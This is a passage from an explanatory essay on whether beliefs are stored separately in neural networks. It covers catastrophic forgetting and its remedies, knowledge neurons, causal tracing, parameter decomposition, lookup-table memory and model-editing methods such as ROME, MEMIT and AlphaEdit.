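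In a separate test, they retrained the network on the old sums together with new sums containing a 3. The network did about equally well on both sets for the first five runs, but over the first 25 runs it learned the old sums faster. A network that started from scratch learned the two sets equally easily, so some information about the old sums must have survived in the weights. French adds that later studies found cases of forgetting that relearning could not reverse so easily.

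Whether the network still "believed" the old sums depends on which disposition we count as belief. It had lost the disposition to give the right answer, but kept a disposition to recover that answer with little practice. People can be in the same position with a language they spoke as children. If we test only for right answers, we can't distinguish someone who has lost a belief completely from someone who needs a brief reminder.

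### Learned alone, lost alone, stored apart

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a person can learn a new belief without disturbing the others, that they can lose an old belief without disturbing the others, and that each belief is stored in its own place. Some of these can be true while others are false, just as a cook can add salt to a soup without affecting the pepper but can't take the salt out again.

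Catastrophic interference shows that a network with shared weights often cannot learn new items without disrupting old ones when gradient descent trains it only on the new items. It is weaker evidence about whether a network can lose one item and keep the rest, because nobody in these experiments tried to remove "1 + 4" while keeping "1 + 5". The researchers were teaching the network something else, and its performance on the old sums got worse as a side effect.

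Interference also suggests that the old and new items share weights. But items can share weights without interfering, as the superposed facts in the four-weight network can, so a lack of interference would not show that they are stored separately.

These experiments pose a problem for Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument. Their conclusion that there are no beliefs applies to us only if networks like theirs give the best account of human memory. If Henry's memory worked like McCloskey and Cohen's network, learning that his keys were in the refrigerator might make him forget much of what he knew about refrigerators. People don't forget like that, so the inseparability that would count against beliefs also makes the network a poor model of a person. An eliminativist can reply that a better training method would make the network forget more as people do, but if the method works by making the stored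 items more discrete, it would also weaken the case against beliefs.

### Practising the old facts

The simplest remedy is to keep practising old items while learning new ones. Hetherington and Seidenberg argued that children learn arithmetic this way, since their exercises mix new problems with familiar ones. They trained a network in five stages of ten runs each, gradually adding harder sums and phasing out sums with 1, which did not appear in the last stage. They then kept training it on the other sums. After 35 runs without practice on sums with 1, during which it saw 2,730 presentations of other problems, the network still got 91% of the sums with 1 right.

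With this remedy, all the sums still share the same weights, and training moves those weights to values that suit both old and new sums. But the network has to train on the old sums again as well as the new ones.

Forgetting can be reduced even without the original items. In 1995 Anthony Robins fed random inputs into a trained network and recorded its outputs. He then trained the network on these input-output pairs, which he called pseudopatterns, together with the new items. The pseudopatterns greatly reduced forgetting, although they worked less well than the original items. The method protects the network's overall mapping from inputs to outputs, so it can preserve a particular fact without anyone identifying it.

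Language models make replay easier because they can generate text that resembles their original training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying data from the original training greatly reduces forgetting, both in base models and in models trained to follow instructions. A low learning rate, meaning smaller weight changes at each step, also reduces forgetting but requires many more steps. Replay allowed a high learning rate without much forgetting. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on the replayed text worked better than training the model on that text again.

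### Making the codes overlap less

Another approach is to reduce the overlap between the hidden activation patterns for different items. French argued in the early 1990s that this overlap is the main reason networks forget. He added a training step that slightly raised the activation of the most active hidden units and lowered that of the rest, so that each item came to use only a few units. This significantly reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many items.

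Of all the remedies, this one comes closest to the view that separate beliefs need separate parts. If two items use different hidden units, they also use different weights leading out of those units. Learning one item then helps less with learning others, and French reports that networks with sparse codes generalize less well to new examples. In a related model called ALCOVE, each hidden unit responds only to inputs near a certain point. Narrowing each unit's range reduces interference, but if the range is narrow enough, the network comes close to having a separate unit for each item.

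Codes can also be well separated even when they share units, as the orthogonal codes for kangaroos and dogs were. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes prototype biasing, a later technique of French's. A second network learned a prototype for each correct answer, and the hidden patterns were pulled towards these prototypes. The resulting patterns were distributed and well separated, and the network forgot significantly less.

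Sometimes a network develops suitable codes without any special step. French cites McRae and Hetherington, who first trained a network on a random sample of items from a highly structured domain. When they later taught it more items from that domain, catastrophic interference disappeared. This may explain why adults can pick up single facts so easily. Henry already knows about keys, cars and refrigerators, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network began with random weights. The result would also fit Ramsey and colleagues' claim that a person can gain one belief alone once they have the background knowledge.

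### A fast learner and a slow one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that mammals avoid catastrophic interference by having two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores a new experience quickly. It later reinstates the experience repeatedly in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, whose connections change a little each time. The neocortex processes other experiences in between, so it learns new material mixed with old.

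They thought the neocortex had to learn slowly to extract what different experiences have in common. Much of what we know about robins comes from learning about other birds and animals. When a network learns about many animals in small steps, weight changes that suit only one animal tend to cancel out, while those that suit several build up. If it fully learned each new fact at once, the most recent facts would influence it too much.

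Part of the evidence came from damage to the hippocampus, which disrupts recent memories more than old ones. In two experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within 24 hours of an experience performed no better than chance when researchers later tested their memory of it. Rats that lost the hippocampus later performed much better. This difference counts against the idea that the brain stores every memory twice from the start and the copy in the hippocampus fades sooner, because the damaged animals would then never remember an older experience better than a recent one.

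On this account, a new belief is at first stored largely apart from a person's older beliefs, and later comes to share connections with them. If this is right, it creates a difficulty for Armstrong's view that a disposition is identical with its causal basis. Clouseau could believe for years that the hotel is closed while the basis of his belief moved from one part of his brain to another, and we would not ordinarily say that he had swapped one belief for another.

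### Protecting the weights that matter

A trainer can also make important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did this in 2017 with a method called elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned an old task, training on the new task minimizes

L(w) = L_new(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

- L_new(w) is the error on the new task when the network has weights w.
- wᵢ* is the value that weight i had at the end of the old task, so (wᵢ − wᵢ*)² grows as the weight moves away from it.
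- Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to the old task, taken from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information. It is large if a small change to that weight would make a large difference to the probabilities of the network's old answers.
- λ sets how much keeping the old task matters compared with learning the new one.
- Σᵢ means that the penalties for all the weights are added together.

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it toward its old value. The springs are stiffer on more important weights, so unimportant weights can move almost freely.

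This method assumes that some weights matter more than others to what the network already knows, which isn't true of the four-weight network. Suppose that network has learned about kangaroos and dogs, with weights (0, 1, 0, 1), and a trainer uses the penalty while teaching it about cats. Every input value is ½ or −½, so with the usual squared error each weight has the same importance, ¼, and the penalty resists changes to all four equally. If L_new is half the squared error and λ is 4, the answer about cats reaches only −0.5 instead of the target of −1, while the answers about kangaroos and dogs move to 0.75 and −1.25. A smaller λ would bring the cat answer closer to −1 but make the other two less accurate.

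The penalty cannot favour the harmless change, from (0, 1, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0, 2), because it scores each weight separately, while the effect on the old answers depends on the weights in combination. A penalty that also included the joint effects of pairs of weights would find this change, but a network with a billion weights has about half a billion billion pairs.

Elastic weight consolidation works best if some weights matter much less to the old task than others. Even then, it measures how much each weight matters to everything the network learned before, so it protects old knowledge as a whole and does not need to separate it into individual facts.

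### Forgetting in large language models

Large language models can also forget when trainers fine-tune them, or train a finished model further on new material. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to models with 1.3 billion parameters. They rephrased each fact to fill its own batch of 64 training examples. To measure forgetting, they scored how closely the models' answers to a different set of factual questions, NaturalQuestions, matched the correct ones.

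Ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, reduced the score on those questions by 89%. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, still reduced it by 71%.

The LoRA result shows that storing new information separately from old information is not enough to prevent interference. The original weights were unchanged, and removing the additions would bring back the old answers. But while the additions were in place, they affected the model's calculations on every question, including those unrelated to the new facts, so the old answers were lost.

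Lin and colleagues' own method limits when the changed weights have an effect. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding a trainable list of 1,024 numbers. For each token, a word or piece of a word, the model looks up only 32 slots in each of four parallel searches. During fine-tuning, they changed 500 slots at a time and froze everything else. They chose slots that the model looked up often for the current batch but rarely for ordinary text, since a slot it looks up for many texts may serve a general purpose, such as helping with grammar. The score on the old questions fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

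Part of the advantage came from a different optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. The researchers used the best optimizer for each method, but their own method still caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same one. Training only the selected slots also caused less forgetting than training every slot that a batch used.

To see how widely the memory spread a fact, Lin and colleagues counted the slots that the model used both for the question and for every rephrasing of the fact. There were typically between 100 and 500. For the fact that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna, there were 169, and changing 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. A fact in this memory therefore uses many slots, but only a small fraction of the million available. Lin and colleagues did not report how much the slots for different facts overlap, or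 whether resetting those 25 would remove only the cat's name. They showed that a model can learn new facts with little effect on what it already knew, but the other two claims remain open.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) extended the method by adding memory layers to models that had been trained without them. These models also learned new material with minimal forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning taught them little and made them much worse at mathematical word problems.

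How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in language models and in models that control robots. Reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better, even when both methods did about equally well on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same pattern across several language models and datasets, using answers from a larger model for the supervised fine-tuning.

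Shenfeld and colleagues could predict how much a model forgot from how far training had moved its probabilities for different answers on the new task. Many settings of the weights can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to reach one that changes those probabilities little. Supervised fine-tuning may change them a lot, depending on the answers it imitates. Both methods can change the same shared weights, so reinforcement learning could cause less forgetting without making the model store its knowledge more separately.

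*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests one way that training on correct answers could make a network forget. If either "marsupial" or "Marsupial" would be correct but all the examples use the capital letter, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to prefer the capital as well as the right category. In the paper's mathematical model, learning such a preference can shift the boundary between categories and make previously correct answers wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewards both forms equally avoids this, at least when the model starts with no preference and random sampling doesn't introduce one. The analysis covers only a very simple model that gives one-token answers, but it suggests that it is difficult to teach a network a fact alone, because the network also learns from the wording of the training examples.

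## Are facts stored in separate places in a transformer's parameters?

Researchers have found parts of transformers that matter much more to some facts than to others, but these parts usually serve several facts. The clearest exceptions are a couple of memorized phrases in small models. Some newer models have a built-in table of memory entries, but the entries belong to phrases rather than facts.

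### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Researchers call this list the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings information from other tokens into each token's list, while the feed-forward part, a small network with one layer of hidden units, works on each list separately. Suppose a model that reads from left to right has to continue "The Space Needle is in downtown". It predicts the next token from the list at "downtown", so any information about the Space Needle has to reach that list through attention.

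The residual stream is an activation pattern, so any lasting store of facts has to be in the weights.

### A feed-forward layer as a memory

Leaving out biases, we can write the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum with one term for each hidden unit:

FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

Here x is the token's list, kᵢ is the list of weights leading into hidden unit i, and vᵢ is the list of weights leading out of it. The rule f turns most negative sums into roughly zero. Each hidden unit therefore measures how well x matches kᵢ, and the layer adds vᵢ in proportion to the match.

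*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) calls kᵢ a "key" and vᵢ a "value", and treats each pair as one row of a memory. Its conjecture was that a key captures a pattern, or several patterns, in the text, and that the value represents which tokens tend to come next. (Attention also has "keys" and "values", but those are activations.)

The six-unit network that sorted marsupials has the same form. Its keys are (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, −1), and both of its values are 1. The kangaroo and wombat inputs each match both keys, so a layer can work as a memory without having a row for each fact.

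### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the hidden units behind particular facts in BERT-base, an early language model that fills in blanks. They used 27,738 facts of 34 kinds, such as that the capital of Ireland is Dublin, and worded each fact in several ways.

For each wording, they raised one unit's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. At each step they measured how much a small increase would change the probability of the right answer, then added up the results to score the unit. They kept the units that scored highly for most wordings of the same fact and called them the fact's "knowledge neurons".

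Each fact had 4.13 of these units on average. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When the researchers instead chose units only because they were highly active, setting them to zero lowered the probability by just 1.5%.

The method clearly finds units that matter, but it finds so few partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average was between two and five. Setting these units to zero left most of the right answer's probability intact, so other parts of BERT must have contributed too.

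The units cannot each be exclusive to one fact either. BERT-base has 36,864 of these hidden units, 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. At 4.13 units per fact, 27,738 facts would require about 115,000 units if none were shared, so each unit must be used for at least three facts on average.

Checking that other facts survive when units are suppressed isn't enough to show that those units store a particular fact, because suppressing units that do nothing would also leave other facts intact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compared several ways of finding knowledge neurons in a model that handles images as well as text. Suppressing the units picked out by one earlier method did the least harm to other knowledge but was also less effective at suppressing the target. The paper concludes that those units weren't strongly related to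 any specific knowledge.

### Restoring one activation at a time

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a different method, called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts like the one about the Space Needle. In a normal run, it predicted "Seattle". They then added random noise to the input for the words "The Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. Finally, they ran the model with the same noise, but restored the list at one token in one layer to its value from the normal run and let the rest of the calculation continue. If the right answer became likely again, the restored list had carried the information needed to produce it.

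Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single list of activations, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring a feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring an attention output recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues also froze the feed-forward outputs at that token in their damaged state. Restoring the lists in the lowest layers then no longer helped, which suggests that the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model help recall the fact. They hypothesize that these layers receive a representation of the subject and add memorized information about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

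This is good evidence about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts in general, but much weaker evidence about whether the facts are stored separately from one another. The model could recall many facts in the same layers whether or not each fact has its own parameters there. Meng and colleagues even conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

Dai and colleagues looked at the blank where the answer goes and found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers. Causal tracing found the strongest early effects in GPT-2 XL's middle layers, at the end of the subject's name. These findings are compatible because they come from different models and different tokens.

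### One cause for each fact, or for each kind of fact?

A person can forget the capital of Ireland and still remember the capital of France. If a model had a single mechanism for all capitals, it could hardly lose one of these facts without losing the other.

Budding argues that language models have more than that. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
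- Inputs that concern the same fact lead to their outputs through a common cause. For example, one structure would handle every prompt about where the Eiffel Tower is, and another would handle every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate.
- Inputs that concern the same fact share a property that brings the common cause into play.

Davies thought networks with distributed representations fail the last condition. The activation pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so inputs about coffee may have nothing common to them all. Budding replies that the patterns don't need to match exactly. Language models represent words with similar meanings by nearby lists of numbers, and she argues that this nearness is enough to send them through the same process.

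Her evidence for a common cause comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it gave a new answer about one subject. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated answers unchanged. A model that had memorized each sentence separately would have changed its answer only for the exact sentence used in the edit.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary because some edits failed to carry over and some affected unrelated answers. She also notes that Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits worked about as well in places that causal tracing had not identified, so tracing may not find the common cause reliably.

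Her weaker condition raises a further problem, because prompts about the Eiffel Tower are close to one another but presumably also fairly close to prompts about the Louvre. If nearness is enough to engage the same cause, one cause might handle Parisian landmarks in general. An edit that changes only where the model places the Eiffel Tower shows that the model can learn to treat the two landmarks differently, but not that they had separate causes before, because the edit itself adds something new to the weights.

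The overlap between facts' knowledge neurons is more direct evidence. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts of different kinds shared 0.09. So a fact shared about 30% of its neurons, on average, with another fact of the same kind. Some neurons seem to respond to the relation as much as to the particular fact. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 for a sentence that called Dublin the capital, but 1.27 for one that called it an iconic destination. This suggests that a fact depends partly on neurons for its kind and partly on neurons that most facts of that kind don't use.

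### Splitting the weights into parts

Facts may be stored in separate combinations of weights rather than in separate hidden units. In the four-weight network, every fact used every weight, but the facts could still be separated as combinations of weights. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for finding such combinations without knowing the facts in advance.

When that network stored the facts about kangaroos and dogs, its weights were (0, 1, 0, 1). We can split this list in at least two ways:

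| Split | Contributions to the kangaroo answer | Contributions to the dog answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) | ½ and ½ | −½ and −½ |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) + (−½, ½, −½, ½) | 1 and 0 | 0 and −1 |

Both answers need both pieces under the first split, but under the second each answer needs only one, and we can remove the other piece without changing that answer. Parameter decomposition looks for splits like the second. This partly answers the objection that only an observer's choice divides superposed weights into facts, because the method gives us a reason to prefer one division to another.

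*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, in which the pieces must add up to the original weights, each piece must be simple, and as few as possible must be needed for any input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical by using smaller pieces, each of which reads one direction in the incoming activation pattern and writes to one direction in the output.

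Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to apply it to a whole language model, one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained a second network to predict which pieces the model needed at each token. They then removed the other pieces, wholly or partly, in combinations that an optimizer chose to do as much damage as possible. They trained the pieces to keep the model's output the same despite these removals. Testing combinations matters because two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing either alone would do harm but removing both would not.

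The result was about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. The number of active pieces hardly changed when the researchers halved or quadrupled the number allowed, so it doesn't seem to depend on that limit.

With just the pieces marked as needed, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Searching for damaging combinations for 160 steps instead of 20 moved the model's predictions about 30 times as far from the original's. The division also isn't unique. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report that when decompositions of this model started from different random values, the best-matching pieces had an average similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction.

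Many of the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues describe serve general functions. One responds to the word "it", another responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and a pair that directs attention to recent tokens is active almost all the time. None of these is plausibly a single belief.

Vigouroux and Sharkey came closer to testing single facts. Python programmers usually shorten the names of the software libraries numpy and pandas to "np" and "pd", and the four-layer model had learned both of these similar facts. They looked only for the pieces that the model used to complete "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and left the rest of each weight matrix undivided. They found 77 pieces. They then repeated the search for each prompt alone, and 18 of the 77 matched pieces from the numpy search only, 19 from the pandas search only, and 32 from both.

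They repeated the experiment on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. Removing the pieces specific to one library erased its abbreviation and left predictions for other text almost unchanged. They also swapped the directions that two pairs of pieces wrote to. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code.

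This is the best evidence here that a model can have a separate cause for each fact as well as shared causes for facts of the same kind. By common-sense standards, the two abbreviations are functionally discrete, since the model can lose either one alone. But Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorized sequences are easy to remove, and that knowledge about the world will probably be harder. A model may also have several redundant mechanisms for the same task, and the method could miss some of them. Davies's condition is also more demanding, since it would require the same cause to operate when someone asks in plain English what programmers usually call numpy.

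### Looking phrases up in a table

Instead of searching for separate storage in a trained model, engineers can build it in. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, did this with a module called Engram, which shares its name with the term for a memory trace in a brain. It works as follows:

1. At each token, the module takes the phrases formed by the last two and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
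2. A fixed calculation called a hash turns each phrase into a row number in each of eight tables.
3. The module joins the lists of numbers stored in those rows and compares the result with the token's current residual stream.
4. If the two fit together, a "gate" with a value near 1 lets the stored information into the residual stream. If they conflict, the gate is near 0 and keeps most of it out.

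The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so an observer can work out which rows a phrase will use before running the model. Nobody could do this for the weights of an ordinary feed-forward layer.

Different phrases can still share a row. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model that uses Engram, the tables hold 196 billion parameters in total, and each table has about 16 million rows, far fewer than the number of possible phrases of two to four tokens. But if the hashes spread phrases evenly, two phrases of the same length will almost never share all eight of their rows. *NGM* (2026) lists several other designs that look up learned entries for tokens or phrases, including the one in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

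Cheng and colleagues tested what the tables contributed by switching them off in a trained model with 27 billion parameters. The model kept only 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They concluded that Engram was the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

However, the model had never learned to work without the tables, so switching them off may exaggerate the loss. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model of the same size without tables, and it scored 48.8% on a trivia test, compared with 50.7% for the model with tables. So a transformer can store about as many of these facts in its ordinary weights, but training seems to put them in the tables when tables are available. Switching off all the tables also doesn't show whether one fact can be removed without affecting the others.

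Even if no two entries shared rows, each would correspond to a phrase rather than a belief. An entry for "Princess of Wales" can help the model identify Diana, and many facts about her may then depend on it. A sentence that calls her "Prince Charles's first wife" uses other rows. In the memory that Lin and colleagues used to teach models trivia, the slots used depend on the activation pattern rather than the exact tokens, so different wordings of a fact can share many slots.

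## Can a single fact be changed in a language model without changing others?

Researchers can usually edit a trained language model's weights to change its answer about one subject while its answers about similar subjects stay nearly the same. However, an edit often fails to change other beliefs that should change with it, and thousands of edits can ruin the model. This method, called model editing, is a fairly direct test of whether a network with shared weights can gain or lose one belief at a time, because researchers choose the belief and then check what else has changed.

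### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) after their causal tracing pointed to the middle feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL. In their example, the edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris. Suppose we instead want a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

ROME changes a single weight matrix, the one that leads out of the hidden units in one middle feed-forward layer. Its "key" is the list of all those units' activations at the last token of the subject's name, and its "value" is the layer's whole output at that token. (In the earlier account of feed-forward layers, the keys and values were weights belonging to single hidden units.) The method has three steps:

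1. *Choose the key.* Run the model on short random texts that end with "Eiffel Tower" and average the hidden activations at the last token.
2. *Choose the value.* With the weights frozen, search for an output that would make the model say that the tower is in Rome. The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.
3. *Change the matrix* so that the key produces the value, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

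If W is the old matrix, k the key and v the value, the third step is

new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (u·k), where u = C⁻¹k

The layer's old output for the Eiffel Tower is Wk, so the edit must change that output by v − Wk. The matrix C summarizes which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, and the list u is a direction in which the Eiffel Tower's key stands out from them. "Rank-one" means that every row of the change to W is a multiple of u, so the edit changes the layer's output for another subject, with key x, only in proportion to u·x.

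A layer with two hidden units is enough to show the effect. Its two outputs are scores for "Paris" and "Rome". The first hidden unit has a weight of 1 to the Paris output, and the other three weights are 0. The keys are (2, 1) for the Eiffel Tower, (2, 0) for the Louvre and (2, 0.5) for Notre-Dame, so the layer gives all three landmarks a score of 2 for Paris and 0 for Rome. We want to reverse the scores for the Eiffel Tower alone.

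The simplest method changes the weights in proportion to the Eiffel Tower's key, much as the Hebb rule would. ROME instead uses the vector u, which is proportional to (−1, 12) if the three keys are equally common in the sample.

| Change (scores for Paris, Rome) | Eiffel Tower | Louvre | Notre-Dame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| In proportion to the tower's key | 0, 2 | 0.4, 1.6 | 0.2, 1.8 |
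| ROME | 0, 2 | 2.4, −0.4 | 1.2, 0.8 |

The simplest method makes the model place all three landmarks in Rome. With ROME, the model still places the Louvre and Notre-Dame in Paris, but their scores change. With only two hidden units, no direction is orthogonal to both of their keys, so ROME can only minimize the sum of the squared changes.

### Checking the neighbours

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled. They measured how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, both on the original prompt and on reworded versions. They also tested neighbouring subjects that share the original true answer, as the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower share Paris, and measured how often the model still gave that answer a higher probability than the new one. The table gives their results for single edits to GPT-2 XL.

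| Method | Prefers new answer | Same for paraphrases | Neighbours keep true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME's edits nearly always worked and lowered the score on neighbouring facts by only 2.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning also inserted the new answer, but the model then gave that answer for many neighbouring facts too. Editing the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues' method identified hardly changed the target fact, which is further reason to doubt that those few neurons contain it.

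The results for ROME are good evidence that a model can gain one belief with little effect on similar ones. They aren't conclusive, because the neighbour score compares only two answers. If the edit to the Eiffel Tower also made the model place the Louvre in London, the score would not show this as long as the model still gave Paris a higher probability than Rome.

Meng and colleagues also read what the edited models wrote. When they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model edited with ROME called him the inventor of the first vaccine. It described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Models edited with two other methods described Millikan as a medical scientist.

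### Thousands of edits

People learn thousands of facts, so changing one fact is a limited test of an editing method. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that ROME worked well for up to 10 successive edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, but was getting worse by 32. They proposed MEMIT, which inserts many facts together by finding the weights that minimize the total error over old and new associations. It spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J), starting with the lowest because a change in one layer alters the keys in the next.

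MEMIT still compromises between storing new facts and preserving old ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this compromise by restricting each edit to directions in which the keys of stored facts are close to zero. They found these directions using the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. The same idea let the four-weight network learn about cats without disturbing what it had learned about kangaroos and dogs.

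In principle the protected facts stay exactly the same. But 100,000 keys leave few directions completely unused, so Fang and colleagues also accepted directions that the keys used only slightly. Facts outside the sample aren't protected. If we protected only the Louvre in the two-unit layer, we could move the Eiffel Tower along the unused direction (0, 1). The Louvre's scores would stay at 2 and 0, but Notre-Dame's would become 1 and 1, a tie between Paris and Rome.

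*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiments and extended them to 10,000 edits. The table combines CounterFact results from the three papers, and the scores after 5,000 edits come from the replication.

| Model and edits | Prefers new answer | Same for paraphrases | Neighbours keep true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edits | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
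| ROME, 10,000 in succession | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, no edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT, 2,000 in succession | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 in succession | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 in succession | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

A model that chose between the two answers at random would score about 50% on all three measures. ROME had therefore destroyed most of what the test measures after 10,000 edits, and AlphaEdit had done the same to Llama 3 after 5,000. AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT at 2,000 edits, but the neighbour score had still fallen by more than 20 points.

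According to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the neighbour score declines continuously as researchers edit a model one fact at a time with ROME or MEMIT. The model also forgets facts from earlier edits, and models edited with ROME forgot almost three times as many of these as models edited with MEMIT.

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit may run out of unused directions, as the four-weight network did after its fourth fact. This doesn't fit well with their result on GPT-J, where AlphaEdit's success rate dropped to 48% at 5,000 edits but was back at 98% at 10,000, though they could not say whether the recovery was real. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when they scored well, but a fault in the published code may be part of the cause.

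AlphaEdit's success also depended on the model. After 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8% of the new answers had taken hold and the neighbour score had dropped only from 84% to 80%. With Gemma 2 2B, only 45% of the new answers took hold. Suresh and Hariharan think this may be because Gemma rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, so a change to the weights doesn't have the effect the method calculates. The failure on Gemma comes from the editing method, so it is little evidence about whether Gemma's beliefs are separable.

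CounterFact is also a harsh test because every edit contradicts something true. Inserting true facts is closer to what people do when they learn. When MEMIT inserted 10,000 true facts from another set of questions, zsRE, into GPT-J, the model's accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. But Meng and colleagues had already warned that unrelated questions are a weak test, since edits mostly damage what the model knows about closely related subjects.

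### Consequences that don't follow

If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would be in Italy, and a tourist in Paris couldn't climb it. A model edited to output "Rome" as the tower's location would not have fully acquired the belief if its other outputs contradicted both of these consequences. Researchers call the further changes that should follow from an edit ripple effects.

In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced a test for them, RippleEdits, and found that the editing methods of the time often failed to change a model's knowledge consistently. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the test's six criteria. Some check that the model draws the right conclusions from the new fact, for example by combining it with other facts or applying it when a prompt uses a different name for the tower. Others check that the model keeps facts that shouldn't change, such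 as who designed the tower.

Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction only. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", even though this is one of the simplest consequences of the edit. MEMIT has the same limit. This happens because the edit acts on inputs whose keys resemble the subject's key, and a prompt that mentions only Seattle may not produce such a key.

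By common-sense standards, those two sentences express the same belief, so ROME can change something smaller than a belief. A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would ordinarily be able to name it when asked which famous tower has moved to Rome, unless their memory failed.

Some researchers use "ripple effects" for the opposite problem, unwanted changes. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same subject from effects on seemingly unrelated facts whose activation patterns are close together. It proposes predicting both kinds from the similarity between the model's representations of two facts. The two-unit layer illustrates the second kind, since Notre-Dame's scores changed only because its key resembled the Eiffel Tower's.

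### Editing a fact somewhere else

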